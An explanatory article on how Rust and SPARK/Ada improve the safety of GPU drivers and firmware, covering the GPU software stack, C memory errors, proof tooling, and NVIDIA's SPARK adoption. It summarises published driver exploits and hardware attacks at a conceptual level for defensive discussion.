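# Memory-safe and formally verified languages in GPU firmware and drivers

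## The GPU software stack and what memory-safe and verified languages guarantee

A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs the same calculation on many pieces of data at once. GPUs draw the images on a screen and run machine-learning models. A GPU depends on a driver, which runs mainly on the computer's main processor (the CPU) and prepares the GPU's work, and on firmware, which runs on small processors inside the GPU and manages the hardware. Most of both is written in C and C++, which rely on the programmer to keep every memory access within bounds. Because drivers and firmware run with high privileges, a single out-of-bounds access can give an attacker control of the machine.

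A memory-safe program never reads or writes memory it has no right to, such as memory past the end of a buffer or memory already freed. Rust enforces this partly through its compiler and partly through checks at run time. SPARK, a subset of the language Ada, comes with tools that prove properties of a program mathematically. NVIDIA writes some of its GPU firmware in SPARK and Ada, and Linux developers are writing Rust drivers for GPUs from Apple, NVIDIA and Arm. How much either language helps depends on where the code runs and what the language guarantees there.

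### From the application to the firmware

To draw a frame on the GPU, a game calls a graphics library such as OpenGL or Vulkan. *Tales of the M1 GPU*, Asahi Lina's 2022 account of writing a Rust driver for Apple's GPUs, explains that the library compiles the small programs that run on the GPU's cores and translates drawing calls into lists of commands. The library runs inside the game's process with the game's rights, so an attacker who corrupts it can do only what the game could already do.

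The library then passes its commands to the kernel driver, which runs inside the operating system's kernel. The kernel has full control of the machine. On NVIDIA hardware, the kernel driver allocates GPU memory, submits commands, and writes the GPU's page tables, which map the addresses a program uses to physical locations in memory (Lin, Yan et al., 2026, *GPUBreach*). The GPU's memory management unit uses these tables to keep one program's GPU code from accessing another program's data.

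An attacker who corrupts the kernel driver can take over the whole computer, and any local program can try to do this. The security company Quarkslab examined OpenRM, NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver for Linux, which is written mainly in C. Unprivileged users can make most of OpenRM's calls, and a program can make them directly instead of using NVIDIA's library. Quarkslab combined two bugs to gain read and write access to kernel memory from an ordinary process. NVIDIA fixed both bugs in October 2025.

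The kernel driver and the firmware exchange messages through queues in shared memory, which both the CPU and the GPU can access. Many computers have an IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts a device to the parts of the CPU's memory that the operating system has opened to it, but those parts must include the queues. Anyone who can alter a message can feed false data to the privileged code that receives it.

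Recent NVIDIA GPUs include a GPU System Processor (GSP). Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes NVIDIA's description of it as a RISC-V coprocessor that takes over the initialization and management of the GPU. NVIDIA has split its driver so that one portion runs on the CPU and the other on the GSP. Drivers use the GSP firmware by default on every GPU that supports it, according to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver*, which describes a Rust driver for these GPUs, reports that much of the complexity has moved from the kernel driver into the firmware. Using a safer language in the kernel driver therefore covers a smaller share of the code that manages the GPU than it would have before.

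Apple's design leaves even more to firmware. Asahi Lina found that the macOS kernel driver never accesses the GPU hardware. It fills in data structures in shared memory, and firmware on a coprocessor does the rest, including scheduling and power management. The driver has to manage more than 100 kinds of structure, and the firmware does not check them. A bad pointer makes the firmware crash or overwrite data, and recovering the GPU from a crash requires a full reboot.

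Lin and colleagues count the GSP among the privileged parts of the GPU, which they define as those with powers equal to the kernel driver's, such as access to all GPU memory. An attacker who controls the GSP's firmware could therefore access every program's data on the GPU, and could also send false messages to the host.

Even more trusted code runs on small controllers in NVIDIA GPUs called Falcons. Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes their most trusted mode, in which code can access nearly everything on the chip. The hardware verifies the signature on this code, which is the root of trust because it runs first and checks all later code. FWSEC, a program that runs in this mode, verifies other firmware after a reset before loading it onto the GSP and other controllers, according to Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*. An attacker who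 found an exploitable bug in FWSEC could presumably get the GPU to accept altered firmware for every layer above it.

### How memory errors arise in C

Messages vary in length, so a message usually carries a field that gives its own length. This C function copies the body of a message into a 64-byte buffer:

```c
struct msg {
    uint32_t len;
    uint8_t  data[4096];
};

void receive(const struct msg *m)
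{
    uint8_t buf[64];
    memcpy(buf, m->data, m->len);
    /* ... use buf ... */
}
```

This code doesn't check that `len` is at most 64. If the sender sets it to 100, `memcpy` writes 36 bytes past the end of `buf`. This buffer overflow overwrites whatever the program stores next to the buffer, possibly the function's return address. In that case, an attacker who controls those bytes can choose what the processor runs next.

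In C, the overflow is undefined behaviour, which means the language sets no rules for the operation and the compiled program may do anything. Compilers optimise on the assumption that undefined behaviour never occurs, so the damage can appear far from the faulty line.

Lin and colleagues found a function much like this one in NVIDIA's kernel driver. A message from the GSP can span several slots of a queue, and its first slot holds the number of slots. The driver copies that many slots into a buffer with room for 16. It checks the count against the number of slots waiting in the queue, which the GPU also supplies, but not against the size of the buffer. The researchers had already gained control of the GPU's memory, and they set the count to 17. The last slot overwrote pointers just past the end of the buffer, which let them write four bytes of their choice anywhere in kernel memory. They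 used that write to give their own process root privileges. The IOMMU was on throughout the attack. They also report dozens of other places where the driver uses values from the GPU without checking them.

A use-after-free occurs when a program returns memory to the system but keeps a pointer to it and uses the pointer later. `receive` would have this bug if another part of the driver freed the message during the copy. Quarkslab's exploit used a subtler case. OpenRM places a small record on the running thread's stack (the memory that holds a function's local variables), links it into a global tree, and unlinks it when the operation ends. Quarkslab used another bug to crash the thread while the record was still linked. Linux then freed the thread's stack while the tree still pointed into it, and Quarkslab filled the freed memory with its own tree nodes.

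A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory at the same time, at least one of them writes, and nothing coordinates them. A race can make `receive` overflow even if a programmer adds `if (m->len > sizeof buf) return;` before the copy, because another thread may change `len` after the check and before `memcpy` reads it again.

These classes of error keep appearing in shipping drivers. In May 2026, NVIDIA disclosed flaws that included a use-after-free, an out-of-bounds write, a buffer overflow caused by an incorrect numeric conversion, and a race between a check and the use of the checked value, according to an advisory from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre.

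### What Rust checks, and when

In Rust, every value has one owner, and the program frees the value automatically when the owner goes out of scope. Passing a value that manages memory to another function normally transfers ownership, and the compiler then rejects any use of the old name. Code can also borrow a value through a reference without owning it. At any moment, a value may have either several shared references, which normally allow only reading, or one exclusive reference, which also allows writing, but not both. Each reference has a lifetime, the stretch of the program over which it must stay valid, and the compiler rejects a program in which a reference could outlive its value.

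These rules exclude use-after-free. Safe Rust would reject OpenRM's tree, for instance, because a global structure may not hold a reference to a local variable. Combined with further rules on what threads may share, they also exclude data races. The compiler enforces all these rules before the program runs, so they add no run-time overhead. Rust for Linux argues that GPU drivers stand to gain especially, because they do so much concurrently.

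The compiler cannot know the length of a message that has yet to arrive. For this Rust relies on a check in the running program. The same function in Rust:

```rust
struct Msg {
    len: u32,
    data: [u8; 4096],
}

fn receive(m: &Msg) {
    let mut buf = [0u8; 64];
    let n = m.len as usize;
    buf[..n].copy_from_slice(&m.data[..n]);
    // ... use buf ...
}
```

The programmer has forgotten the check here too. But `buf[..n]` selects the first `n` bytes of the buffer, and Rust compares `n` with the buffer's real size before accessing any of them. If `n` is 100, the program panics, which means it stops in a controlled way. ANSSI's *Language guarantees*, a page by France's national cybersecurity agency, treats a panic as well-defined behaviour and lists the absence of buffer overflows among Rust's guarantees.

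A panic in a kernel driver is still a failure, because an attacker who can no longer take over the machine with an overlong message may still be able to crash it. The better version calls `buf.get_mut(..n)`, which returns either the requested bytes or a "none" value that the programmer has to handle, so the driver can drop the message and keep running.

A driver must do some things that the compiler cannot check, such as calling the kernel's C functions or writing to a hardware register at a fixed address. Rust allows these operations only in blocks marked `unsafe`. The Rust Project keeps the list of such operations short. It includes calling unsafe functions (all C functions count as unsafe), following raw pointers, and a few rarer operations. Inside an `unsafe` block, the programmer, not the compiler, must ensure that these operations follow Rust's safety rules.

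Most driver authors should rarely need to write an unsafe block. In the Linux kernel, Rust layers around C interfaces, called abstractions, contain the unsafe code and offer ordinary functions to drivers. An abstraction has to be sound, which the Rust Project's *Behavior considered undefined* defines to mean that no safe code using it can trigger undefined behaviour. For example, a function might take an address and a length from its caller and return the bytes stored there. If the function is not marked as unsafe to call, any driver can pass a wrong length and read memory it has no right to, without any unsafe block of its own. The function is therefore unsound, and the fault is in the abstraction rather than the driver.

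A Rust driver is guaranteed to be memory-safe only if all the unsafe code it relies on is sound and the C code around it has no undefined behaviour. The Rust Project warns that undefined behaviour in a C function affects the entire program, which in Linux is the kernel, written almost entirely in C. People also have to judge whether unsafe code is sound, because the Rust Project has no formal model of what such code may do and describes its list of undefined behaviour as incomplete.

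Such a judgement could go wrong with OpenRM's tree. A Rust programmer could build the same tree with unsafe code and rely on Rust's automatic clean-up to unlink each record when its function ends. According to the Rust Project, the language relies on nobody freeing a stack frame without first running the clean-up code for its variables. But the kernel crash that Quarkslab provoked frees the stack without clean-up, so the use-after-free would return.

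### From memory safety to proof

Rust turned the overlong message into a controlled stop. With SPARK a programmer can prove, before the program runs, that no such stop will ever occur. The programmer writes contracts, conditions that must hold before or after a routine runs, and the tools try to prove that the code meets them for every possible input. A SPARK version of the copy might have this declaration:

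```ada
type Bytes is array (Positive range <>) of Unsigned_8;
subtype Packet is Bytes (1 .. 4096);
subtype Buffer is Bytes (1 .. 64);

procedure Receive (Data : Packet; Len : Natural; Buf : in out Buffer)
  with Pre  => Len <= Buf'Length,
       Post => Buf (1 .. Len) = Data (1 .. Len);
```

The line that begins with `Pre` is the precondition, which requires that the length not exceed the size of the buffer. Given this precondition, the tools can prove that the copy stays in bounds. They also require a proof that the precondition holds at every call to `Receive`. If a caller takes `Len` straight from a message without checking it, that proof fails because the field could hold any number, and the failure alerts the developer to the missing check. The `Post` line is the postcondition, which states that the first `Len` bytes of the buffer now equal those of the message. IEEE SecDev's *SPARK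 Tutorial Slides* (2019) use the two conditions in the same way for a one-line procedure that replaces a character in a string. The precondition, that the index lies within the string, is there to exclude runtime errors, and the postcondition states what the procedure is for.

That gives three levels of assurance, each stronger than the one before.

- **Memory safety.** The program never touches memory it has no right to, though it may stop with an error. Safe Rust provides this, on the conditions above.
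- **Absence of runtime errors.** A proof shows that no overflow, out-of-range index, division by zero or similar fault can occur. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice*, a guide by the company behind the SPARK tools, names this level "Silver" and recommends it as the default for critical software. Developers can then remove the run-time checks from the finished program, which brings its speed close to that of C.
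- **Proof that the code meets its specification.** At AdaCore's "Gold" level the proof covers selected properties, for example that a device moves only between permitted states. At "Platinum" the contracts cover everything the code is required to do.

The difference matters most for code like FWSEC. A firmware loader could be memory-safe and free of runtime errors and still accept an image with a bad signature. Ruling this out requires a contract that forbids it and a proof that the code meets the contract. Such proofs take skilled labour, and AdaCore describes Platinum as rare and usually confined to small parts of an application. The Silver guarantee also does not cover running out of memory or any routine that the developers have told the tools to skip.

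### What no language excludes

A proof shows only that code meets its specification, which may not rule out every bug. The postcondition of `Receive` covers the first `Len` bytes of the buffer but not the rest. If the rest still holds part of an earlier message from another program, and later code sends all 64 bytes, the driver leaks data even though every proof succeeded.

Ordinary logic errors remain where nobody has written a specification. GPU drivers are prone to a serious one, which is writing the wrong number into a GPU's page tables. To the CPU, these tables are plain numbers in memory, so the mistake breaks no rule of Rust, yet it may expose one program's data to another. Rust for Linux notes that well-designed types can catch certain logic errors at compile time. The Rust Project considers it impractical to rule out others altogether, such as deadlocks, in which two threads wait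 for each other forever.

Hardware faults can also compromise correct code. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Lin and colleagues used this attack on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, to gain the control they then used to attack the kernel driver. They found 34 flips in the six memory banks they tested, nine of them usable. Flipping one bit in a page table let their program change its own page tables, and so read and write all of the GPU's memory. With the vulnerable memory locations mapped in advance, this took 17 seconds on average. They assumed that the GPU's memory error correction was off, which is the default at two cloud providers. *GPUThor* (2026) extends such attacks to GPUs with error correction on.

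No choice of language would have prevented those flips. But the step from the GPU to the host needed the unchecked count in the C driver, and a bounds check there would have blocked it. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend that drivers treat everything from the GPU as untrusted.

These guarantees also don't cover side channels, which leak information through timing or power use, because the type rules and contracts described here constrain a program's values, not how long it takes to compute them. Lin and colleagues needed a side channel for their attack, using the delay of their own memory accesses to tell when the driver had created a new page table.

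Shared memory causes the most trouble in practice, since a device can write to it at any time. The Rust function above takes a shared reference, `&Msg`, and the Rust Project requires that the memory behind such a reference stay unchanged while the reference is in use. If `m` pointed straight into a queue that the GPU can write to, the function would have undefined behaviour as soon as the GPU wrote to it. Similarly, a SPARK programmer must declare such memory as volatile so that the tools treat the value as possibly different at each read. Without that declaration, the proof rests on a false assumption.

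In either language, the remedy is to copy the message once into private memory, then check and use only the copy. In Rust, copying the message requires unsafe code, so the programmer must ensure that this step is correct. The compiler also cannot track what the GPU does with an address the driver gives it. If the driver frees a buffer too early, the GPU may continue writing to it after the kernel has reused the memory. A GPU controlled by an attacker can also send a message with a valid length but false contents, which only the driver's own logic can reject.

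## NVIDIA's use of SPARK and Ada in GPU firmware

NVIDIA began converting firmware from C to SPARK in late 2018, and by 2022 many of its products shipped with SPARK components. Nearly all public information about this work comes from NVIDIA or AdaCore, which sells the tools, and outsiders cannot inspect most of the firmware. However, the tools are open source, and a small routine is enough to show what they prove.

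### How the tools prove a routine

Firmware that loads other firmware usually starts by reading a header, which describes the rest of the image. This SPARK routine copies a header of up to 64 bytes out of a 64 KB image and into private memory:

```ada
type Bytes is array (Natural range <>) of Unsigned_8;
subtype Image_Bytes  is Bytes (0 .. 65_535);
subtype Header_Bytes is Bytes (0 .. 63);

procedure Copy_Header
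  (Image  : Image_Bytes;
   Start  : Natural;
   Len    : Natural;
   Header : in out Header_Bytes)
with
  Pre => Len <= 64 and then Start <= 65_536 - Len
is
begin
   for I in 0 .. Len - 1 loop
      Header (I) := Image (Start + I);
   end loop;
end Copy_Header;
```

`Start` is the header's position in the image, and `Len` is the header's length. Both are of type `Natural`, so each can range from 0 to 2,147,483,647. The precondition requires that the header fit in the buffer and lie entirely inside the image.

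GNATprove, the program that analyses SPARK code, begins with simpler checks. *The Work of Proof in SPARK* (Dross, 2022) explains that GNATprove works out which data each routine reads and writes. The program rejects code that might read an uninitialised variable or in which changing one object could silently change another. If `Header` overlapped `Image` in memory, for example, each write to the header would alter the image, and any later reasoning about the image would be wrong.

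GNATprove then translates the code and its contracts into the language of Why3, a verification platform from the French research institute Inria. This non-executable translation serves only to produce logical formulas, called verification conditions or proof obligations. If all of them are true, the program meets its contracts and no check in it can fail.

Ada requires a check wherever an operation might go wrong, and each check yields at least one obligation. The line inside the loop yields three:

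- `Header (I)` must stay inside the buffer, so I has to lie between 0 and 63.
- `Start + I` must fit in an integer, so the sum can be at most 2,147,483,647.
- `Image (Start + I)` must stay inside the image, so the sum has to lie between 0 and 65,535.

A proof may use any fact guaranteed to hold at that point in the program. The loop guarantees that 0 ≤ I ≤ Len − 1, and the precondition guarantees that Len ≤ 64 and Start ≤ 65,536 − Len.

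Why3 passes each obligation to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements about numbers, arrays and similar objects can all be true. The solver assumes the opposite of what it has to prove and looks for a contradiction. For the first obligation, the opposite is that I is greater than 63 (it can't be negative, because the loop starts at 0). But I ≤ Len − 1 and Len ≤ 64 give I ≤ 63. No values satisfy all these statements, so the access is safe for every input. For the third, adding I ≤ Len − 1 to Start ≤ 65,536 − Len gives Start + I ≤ 65,535. This also proves the second, since 65,535 is below the integer limit.

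Dross lists three solvers, Alt-Ergo, cvc5 and Z3, which the tool runs one after another until one finds a proof. According to *Alternative Provers*, a page of AdaCore's SPARK manual, only cvc5 runs by default, and developers can add others by choosing a higher level. SPARK encodes the same program differently to suit the solvers' different strengths. It represents machine integers as ordinary mathematical integers for Alt-Ergo, but can use strings of bits for the other two, which work better for code that shifts and masks.

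If the programmer leaves out the precondition, GNATprove assumes nothing about the values a caller might pass, as AdaCore's *Proof of Program Integrity* explains. `Len` could be two billion, so GNATprove can no longer prove any of the three obligations and warns that the two array accesses and the addition might fail. It may also give a counterexample, such as `Len = 65`, where the last pass through the loop writes to `Header (64)`, one byte past the end. A C compiler would normally accept the equivalent code without a warning.

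The programmer can fix this by testing the values inside the routine or by restoring the precondition, which leaves the test to the callers.

The precondition must also be written so that evaluating it cannot overflow. Many programmers would write the seemingly equivalent `Start + Len <= 65_536`, but this sum overflows if `Start` is close to the largest integer. Dross notes that GNATprove also checks whether evaluating a precondition could cause an error, so it would flag this version. In C, an unsigned sum would wrap round to a small value, and the bounds check would pass when it should fail.

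### False alarms and stronger proofs

GNATprove checks one routine at a time. When it checks a caller, it uses only the contract of the called routine, not its code. This keeps verification manageable for large programs but also produces false alarms.

Dross gives the example of a procedure that adds one to a number but whose postcondition requires only that the number increase. A second procedure sets a number to 0 and calls the first one twice. The result is 2, but GNATprove reports a possible overflow at the second call, because the postcondition would also allow the first call to raise the number to the largest integer. Changing the postcondition to `X = X'Old + 1` removes the false alarm.

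A failed proof in SPARK can mean a bug, a contract that is too weak, or a true statement that the solvers could not prove in the time allowed. No algorithm can decide all such statements. SPARK's designers accepted false alarms so that a successful proof would be trustworthy.

The proof of `Copy_Header` shows only that the routine never goes out of bounds. A routine that copied nothing at all would pass as well. To prove that it copies the right bytes, the programmer adds a postcondition, `(for all K in 0 .. Len - 1 => Header (K) = Image (Start + K))`. Because of the loop, the tool also needs an invariant, a statement that holds on every pass. It goes at the end of the loop body:

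```ada
pragma Loop_Invariant
  (for all K in 0 .. I => Header (K) = Image (Start + K));
```

The loop invariant is that every byte up to position I already matches the image. GNATprove proves that it holds on the first pass, and that if it holds on one pass, it holds on the next. After the last pass, I equals Len − 1, so the postcondition follows. AdaCore points out that developers run the tool the same way for this proof as for proving the absence of runtime errors. The two levels of assurance differ only in what the developers have specified.

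Specifying more of a program's behavior can take longer than writing the program. *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness*, which SPARK's developers published in 2024, describes a library of red-black trees, a structure for keeping data sorted. Its contracts were twice as long as its code, and its "ghost" code, which only guides the solvers and which the compiler removes, was five times as long. NVIDIA therefore had good reason to begin with small programs.

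### The trial of late 2018

In AdaCore's case study *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*, Daniel Rohrer, NVIDIA's vice president of software security, says that with C and testing, his engineers could never tell when they had finished securing a program. He wanted a way to tell, and the security team responded by asking, "What if we just stopped using C?", a proposal Rohrer calls fairly heretical.

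In the last quarter of 2018, a small NVIDIA team tried SPARK on two existing programs. One ran without an operating system and served as the root of trust for code on several other security processors. The other ran on a real-time operating system and resized protected memory regions. A mistake in either could undo the protection of much larger programs. SPARK code can link with C, so NVIDIA could convert these two programs and leave less critical code in C.

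The team converted nearly all of both programs from C in three months. Rohrer says the task was awkward for AdaCore because the firmware ran on a custom chip whose registers had side effects. Writing to one might start an operation elsewhere on the chip, and the next read might return a different value from the one written. Ordinary SPARK variables don't behave this way, so the team had to model the registers before it could prove anything about code that used them.

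The team concluded that better security and more efficient verification offset the cost of training and experimentation. NVIDIA's safety assessor reviewed the results and accepted mixing SPARK with C. The assessor preferred SPARK to C and C++ for safety-critical work if the developers had enough training.

AdaCore does not give the size of either program, the number of bugs that the conversion exposed, or the share of the new code that the team had proved by the end of the three months. Rewriting a program in SPARK takes less work than proving it. So the trial is decent evidence that firmware engineers can learn the language quickly and adapt it to unusual hardware, but weaker evidence that the resulting firmware had fewer bugs.

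### The 2019 announcement and the growth that followed

Ochem (2019), in *NVIDIA is joining the Ada and SPARK adopter wave*, announced on 5 February 2019 that NVIDIA had chosen SPARK and Ada for its next generation of security-critical GPU firmware, to run on RISC-V microcontrollers. RISC-V is an open instruction set that any company can use to design a processor. NVIDIA had started replacing its Falcon controllers with RISC-V ones in 2016, and changing processors was presumably a convenient time to change languages too.

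Help Net Security's *AdaCore enhances security-critical firmware with NVIDIA* reported that NVIDIA would rewrite selected firmware from C, partly to make it easier to comply with ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Sundaram's NVIDIA post, *Maximum Security Vision*, mentions savings of nearly 40 percent in cost and time. That figure comes from the consultancy VDC Research's study of industries with strict safety standards, not from NVIDIA's firmware.

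At the end of the trial, NVIDIA had five developers trained in SPARK. By the second quarter of 2022, it had over fifty, out of more than 25,000 employees. Varun Kumar, who manages the GPU firmware security team, had 20 engineers writing SPARK components. His team is responsible for the code that starts a GPU, verifies and updates its firmware, and helps the device recover from failure.

According to Thinkst's *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?*, which carries the abstract of a 2025 NVIDIA talk, each NVIDIA chipset now contains 10 to 40 RISC-V cores, and the company's total shipments passed one billion cores in 2024. That total includes any cores that run no SPARK. NVIDIA applies SPARK to selected components and never set out to replace all of its C.

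### Which components, and what NVIDIA proved about them

AdaCore's case study names these uses of SPARK, among others:

- **Image authentication and integrity checks** for the GPU's firmware as a whole. This code decides whether the GPU will accept a firmware image.
- **Parts of the boot ROM**, the code that the manufacturer fixes permanently in the chip. NVIDIA can't replace it after the chip has left the factory, so a bug there may last as long as the hardware.
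- **Secure monitor firmware**, highly privileged code that controls access to a processor's protected functions.
- **Parts of an isolation kernel** for an embedded operating system, which keeps programs on the same processor apart, along with libraries that make the kernel easier to prove.

*Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness* adds hypervisors, which run several operating systems on one machine, and drivers for automotive safety.

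AdaCore reports different levels of proof for different parts of this work:

| Component | Absence of runtime errors | Proof against a specification |
|---|---|---|
| GPU start-up, secure boot and firmware update | Yes, according to the team's manager | No such claim |
| Image authentication, boot ROM, secure monitor | Only a general claim about NVIDIA's "most critical components" | No separate claim |
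| Critical parts of the isolation kernel | Yes | Yes, against a model of the kernel |
| "Root-of-trust applications" | Yes | Yes, but AdaCore does not name them |

The isolation kernel is the clearest case where NVIDIA needed to prove more than the absence of runtime errors, because a kernel free of such errors could still give one program access to another's memory. Cameron Buschardt, the engineer responsible for the kernel's architecture, needed a proof that the critical parts of the code do exactly what the corresponding parts of a model do.

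It is less clear what NVIDIA has proved about its root-of-trust applications. According to the case study, NVIDIA proves that they conform to their specifications. AdaCore's web page for the same case study describes the result as the absence of "unspecified behaviors", which would normally be a weaker claim. *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness* presents NVIDIA as an example of the "Gold" level, so the proofs probably cover only some of what these programs are meant to do.

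### How well the reported benefits hold up

The claim that SPARK does not slow code down also comes from Buschardt. He compared new SPARK modules with equivalent C modules, found that they compiled to almost identical assembly code, and saw no difference in performance.

The claim is plausible, because Buschardt's team had proved all of its properties and could leave out the run-time checks. It would not apply to SPARK code with incomplete proofs, which needs at least some of the checks. AdaCore also gives no measurements. A better-documented example comes from outside NVIDIA. *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness* reports that SPARKNaCl, a SPARK rewrite of the C cryptography library TweetNaCl, creates one kind of digital signature more than three times as fast as the original on a 32-bit RISC-V processor. This shows that proved code need not be slow, although the comparison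 favors SPARK because TweetNaCl's designers aimed for compact code rather than speed.

Development took less time than NVIDIA's managers had feared. James Xu, who manages GPU software security, had guessed that SPARK would take twice as long as C, and later called the actual effect "a minor annoyance". But these results were for small, well-isolated pieces of code. Buschardt remembers the first attempts to prove complicated algorithms as disastrous.

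NVIDIA's staff also report that proofs reduce the need for review. Xu tells outside auditors not to read the code line by line for misused pointers and overflowing indexes, because the tools have ruled them out. This advice is reasonable for those bugs in fully proved code, but reviewers still have to judge whether the contracts specify the right behavior.

A developer can also overrule GNATprove when it cannot prove a check, either by marking the check as justified or by telling the tool to assume some fact without proof. One false assumption can invalidate every proof that relies on it. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions*, part of the company's published development process for automotive software, therefore requires a second engineer to review all such justifications. Reviewers have fewer things to look for than in C, but some of them are subtle.

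In the case study, Xu says that "about 70% of the common CVEs simply can't occur in SPARK." He doesn't list the CVEs, so it isn't clear whether the 70% refers to NVIDIA's own vulnerabilities, to firmware in general, or to all software. Elsewhere he describes crossing out large parts of the CWE list, which catalogues kinds of weakness, whereas each CVE is a single vulnerability. Some kinds are far more common than others, so ruling out 70% of the kinds wouldn't necessarily rule out 70% of the vulnerabilities.

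The claim is sound in a narrower form. If the tools prove that a program has no runtime errors, it has no buffer overflows, so any CVE that consists of a buffer overflow could not have occurred in it. NVIDIA needed no data to assert this, because it follows from what the proof means. Data would be needed to show how many vulnerabilities the firmware had before and after the change, and the case study contains no such counts. One reason is that Xu's and Varun Kumar's teams used SPARK for new components and had no C version to compare. But the two programs in the 2018 trial did have C versions, and a list of the bugs found during their conversion would have been very informative.

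The remaining 30% also matters more in this code than elsewhere, because it would include logic errors, and a logic error in code that authenticates firmware can be as damaging as an overflow. AdaCore nonetheless promises "the highest possible assurance against cyberattacks" on its web page, a much stronger claim than any in the case study.

### Device attestation

Since the case study, AdaCore has published a more detailed account of one NVIDIA component. A data-centre server may need to check that a GPU or network card is genuine and is running the correct firmware, a process called attestation. The server sends the device a challenge that only the holder of a secret key can answer, and can also request measurements of the firmware. The industry standard for these exchanges is the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM).

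SPDM messages are difficult to read safely because some fields are present only when other fields have certain values. AdaCore's *Using RecordFlux and SPARK to Implement SPDM for Secure Computing* (2023) describes how NVIDIA and AdaCore dealt with this by specifying the message formats and the order of the exchanges in RecordFlux, a special-purpose language. A program then generated SPARK code from the specification, so they did not write the message-reading code by hand.

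AdaCore illustrates the idea with a message that begins with a one-byte tag. If the tag is 1, a length and a block of data follow. If the tag is 3, nothing follows, and any other tag makes the message invalid. A careless programmer might read the length without checking the tag, and so treat whatever bytes come next as a length. For the SPDM code, SPARK's tools proved that every access to a field is valid, which rules out this mistake. They also proved that the code has no buffer overflows, integer overflows or other runtime errors, and that several critical components have specific functional properties.

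About 3,000 lines of RecordFlux produced 135,000 lines of SPARK, which compiled to less than 35 KB on a 64-bit RISC-V processor. Because of the proofs, the engineers don't have to review the generated code by hand and can concentrate on checking that the 3,000 lines they wrote match the standard. They also tested the result against OpenSPDM, an existing implementation. AdaCore has put a version of the code online, so outsiders can examine this part of NVIDIA's SPARK work.

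Code that implements a standard perfectly still has the standard's flaws. Researchers who modelled version 1.2 of SPDM found a critical attack on the protocol itself, which worked against the official C implementation and one in Rust. The maintainers have since corrected the standard. NVIDIA's library implements part of version 1.1, so the attack may not apply to it, but proving that the library has no runtime errors could not have revealed a flaw of this kind.

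AdaCore wrote in 2023 that NVIDIA would build the library into the firmware of its own microcontrollers and microprocessors. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists several network products that attest with SPDM 1.1, including ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3. That version matches the library's, which suggests but doesn't establish that these products use the SPARK code.

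### The automotive process of 2025

In June 2025, AdaCore and NVIDIA announced a process for developing automotive software in Ada and SPARK. AdaCore's *Ada and SPARK enter the automotive ISO-26262 market with NVIDIA* links the process to DRIVE OS, NVIDIA's operating system for autonomous vehicles, and calls it an "off-the-shelf" process for others to follow. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia drives Ada and SPARK into driverless cars* includes similar praise, including a comment that large companies rarely open up their internal certification processes to this degree.

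NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the process, however, warns that companies should not use it as it stands, and that it does not represent either NVIDIA's or AdaCore's current internal practice. TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, reviewed the first version but has not promised to accept software that follows the process.

The process covers software up to ASIL D, the strictest level in ISO 26262, which is for faults that could kill people. It applies only to units written entirely in Ada, with no C or assembly mixed in. It also leaves out concurrency and the conversion of existing C code. These are large gaps for GPU firmware, which often has to work alongside C. The most useful part for judging NVIDIA's firmware is probably the list of GNATprove's assumptions, with a remedy for each.

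### What the proofs take for granted

Some of these assumptions concern hardware. Suppose a device register should contain either 1 or 3, and a SPARK program gives it a type with only those two values. The tools may then prove that the program handles every case. If a faulty device returns 7, that proof no longer applies. GNATprove can miss this problem when it has no reliable model of the memory at the register's address, but it always issues a warning in that case. NVIDIA requires a peer review before anyone suppresses the warning.

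The proofs don't cover running out of memory, so NVIDIA's process bans heap allocation (requesting memory as the program runs) from routines that have to return. Developers check separately that the stack is large enough.

In practice, the most important assumption is probably that C code passes valid values to SPARK routines. GNATprove can prove that SPARK code calls `Copy_Header` correctly, but it does not analyse C code that calls the same routine. The proof covers only lengths of up to 64, so if a C function passes a length of 100 and the developers have removed the run-time checks, the SPARK routine will write past the end of its buffer, just as a C routine would. A team can prevent this by checking all the values where C code calls into SPARK, before any proved routine uses them.

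Calls from SPARK to C have a similar problem. The tools prove that the call meets the C function's precondition, but they cannot prove that the function satisfies its postcondition, so NVIDIA has to test that. Marko Mitic of NVIDIA discussed this in a talk with a colleague, Adam Zabrocki, at the security conference DEF CON in August 2025, summarised in AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025). Mitic presented this arrangement as an advantage because it lets a company adopt SPARK one piece at a time. It also means that a proved component may depend on C code that has only been tested.

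The tools could contain mistakes too. Dross notes that the proof covers the source code and relies on the compiler to translate it correctly. AdaCore's *SPARK Architecture, Quality Assurance and Maturity* says that third parties develop most of the components after the translation step. AdaCore records known errors that could lead the tool to accept a false proof and explains how to detect whether a program might trigger them.

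### Attacks on the processor

Security researchers attacked SPARK firmware directly in 2021. Zabrocki and Alex Matrosov presented the work at DEF CON that August, and *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (Moy, 2021) describes it. The work began as an exercise in which NVIDIA specialists attacked the company's own products. They assessed SPARK from an attacker's point of view and extended a reverse-engineering tool to study the compiled firmware.

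The researchers found a weakness in the RISC-V instruction set, the specification of how such processors behave. They exploited it by "glitching" an NVIDIA chip, or disturbing the hardware so that it briefly malfunctioned. The full title of the 2021 DEF CON talk *Glitching RISC-V chips* also mentions corruption of MTVEC, the register that holds the address of a RISC-V processor's error-handling code.

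A SPARK proof assumes that the processor executes the program's instructions correctly, and in this case that assumption failed. The proof covers what the source code means, so it can apply to a real chip only while the chip meets its specification.

A loader tests that `Len` is at most 64 before calling `Copy_Header`, and the proof that the copy is safe relies on that test. If a glitch makes the processor skip the test, the routine copies whatever length the attacker supplied. A run-time check inside the loop might still stop the copy, but developers often remove such checks from proved code. The proof makes them redundant only if the hardware works correctly. For a boot ROM or a root of trust, whose attackers may have physical access to the device, it could be worth keeping some of the checks even though they make the code slower and larger.

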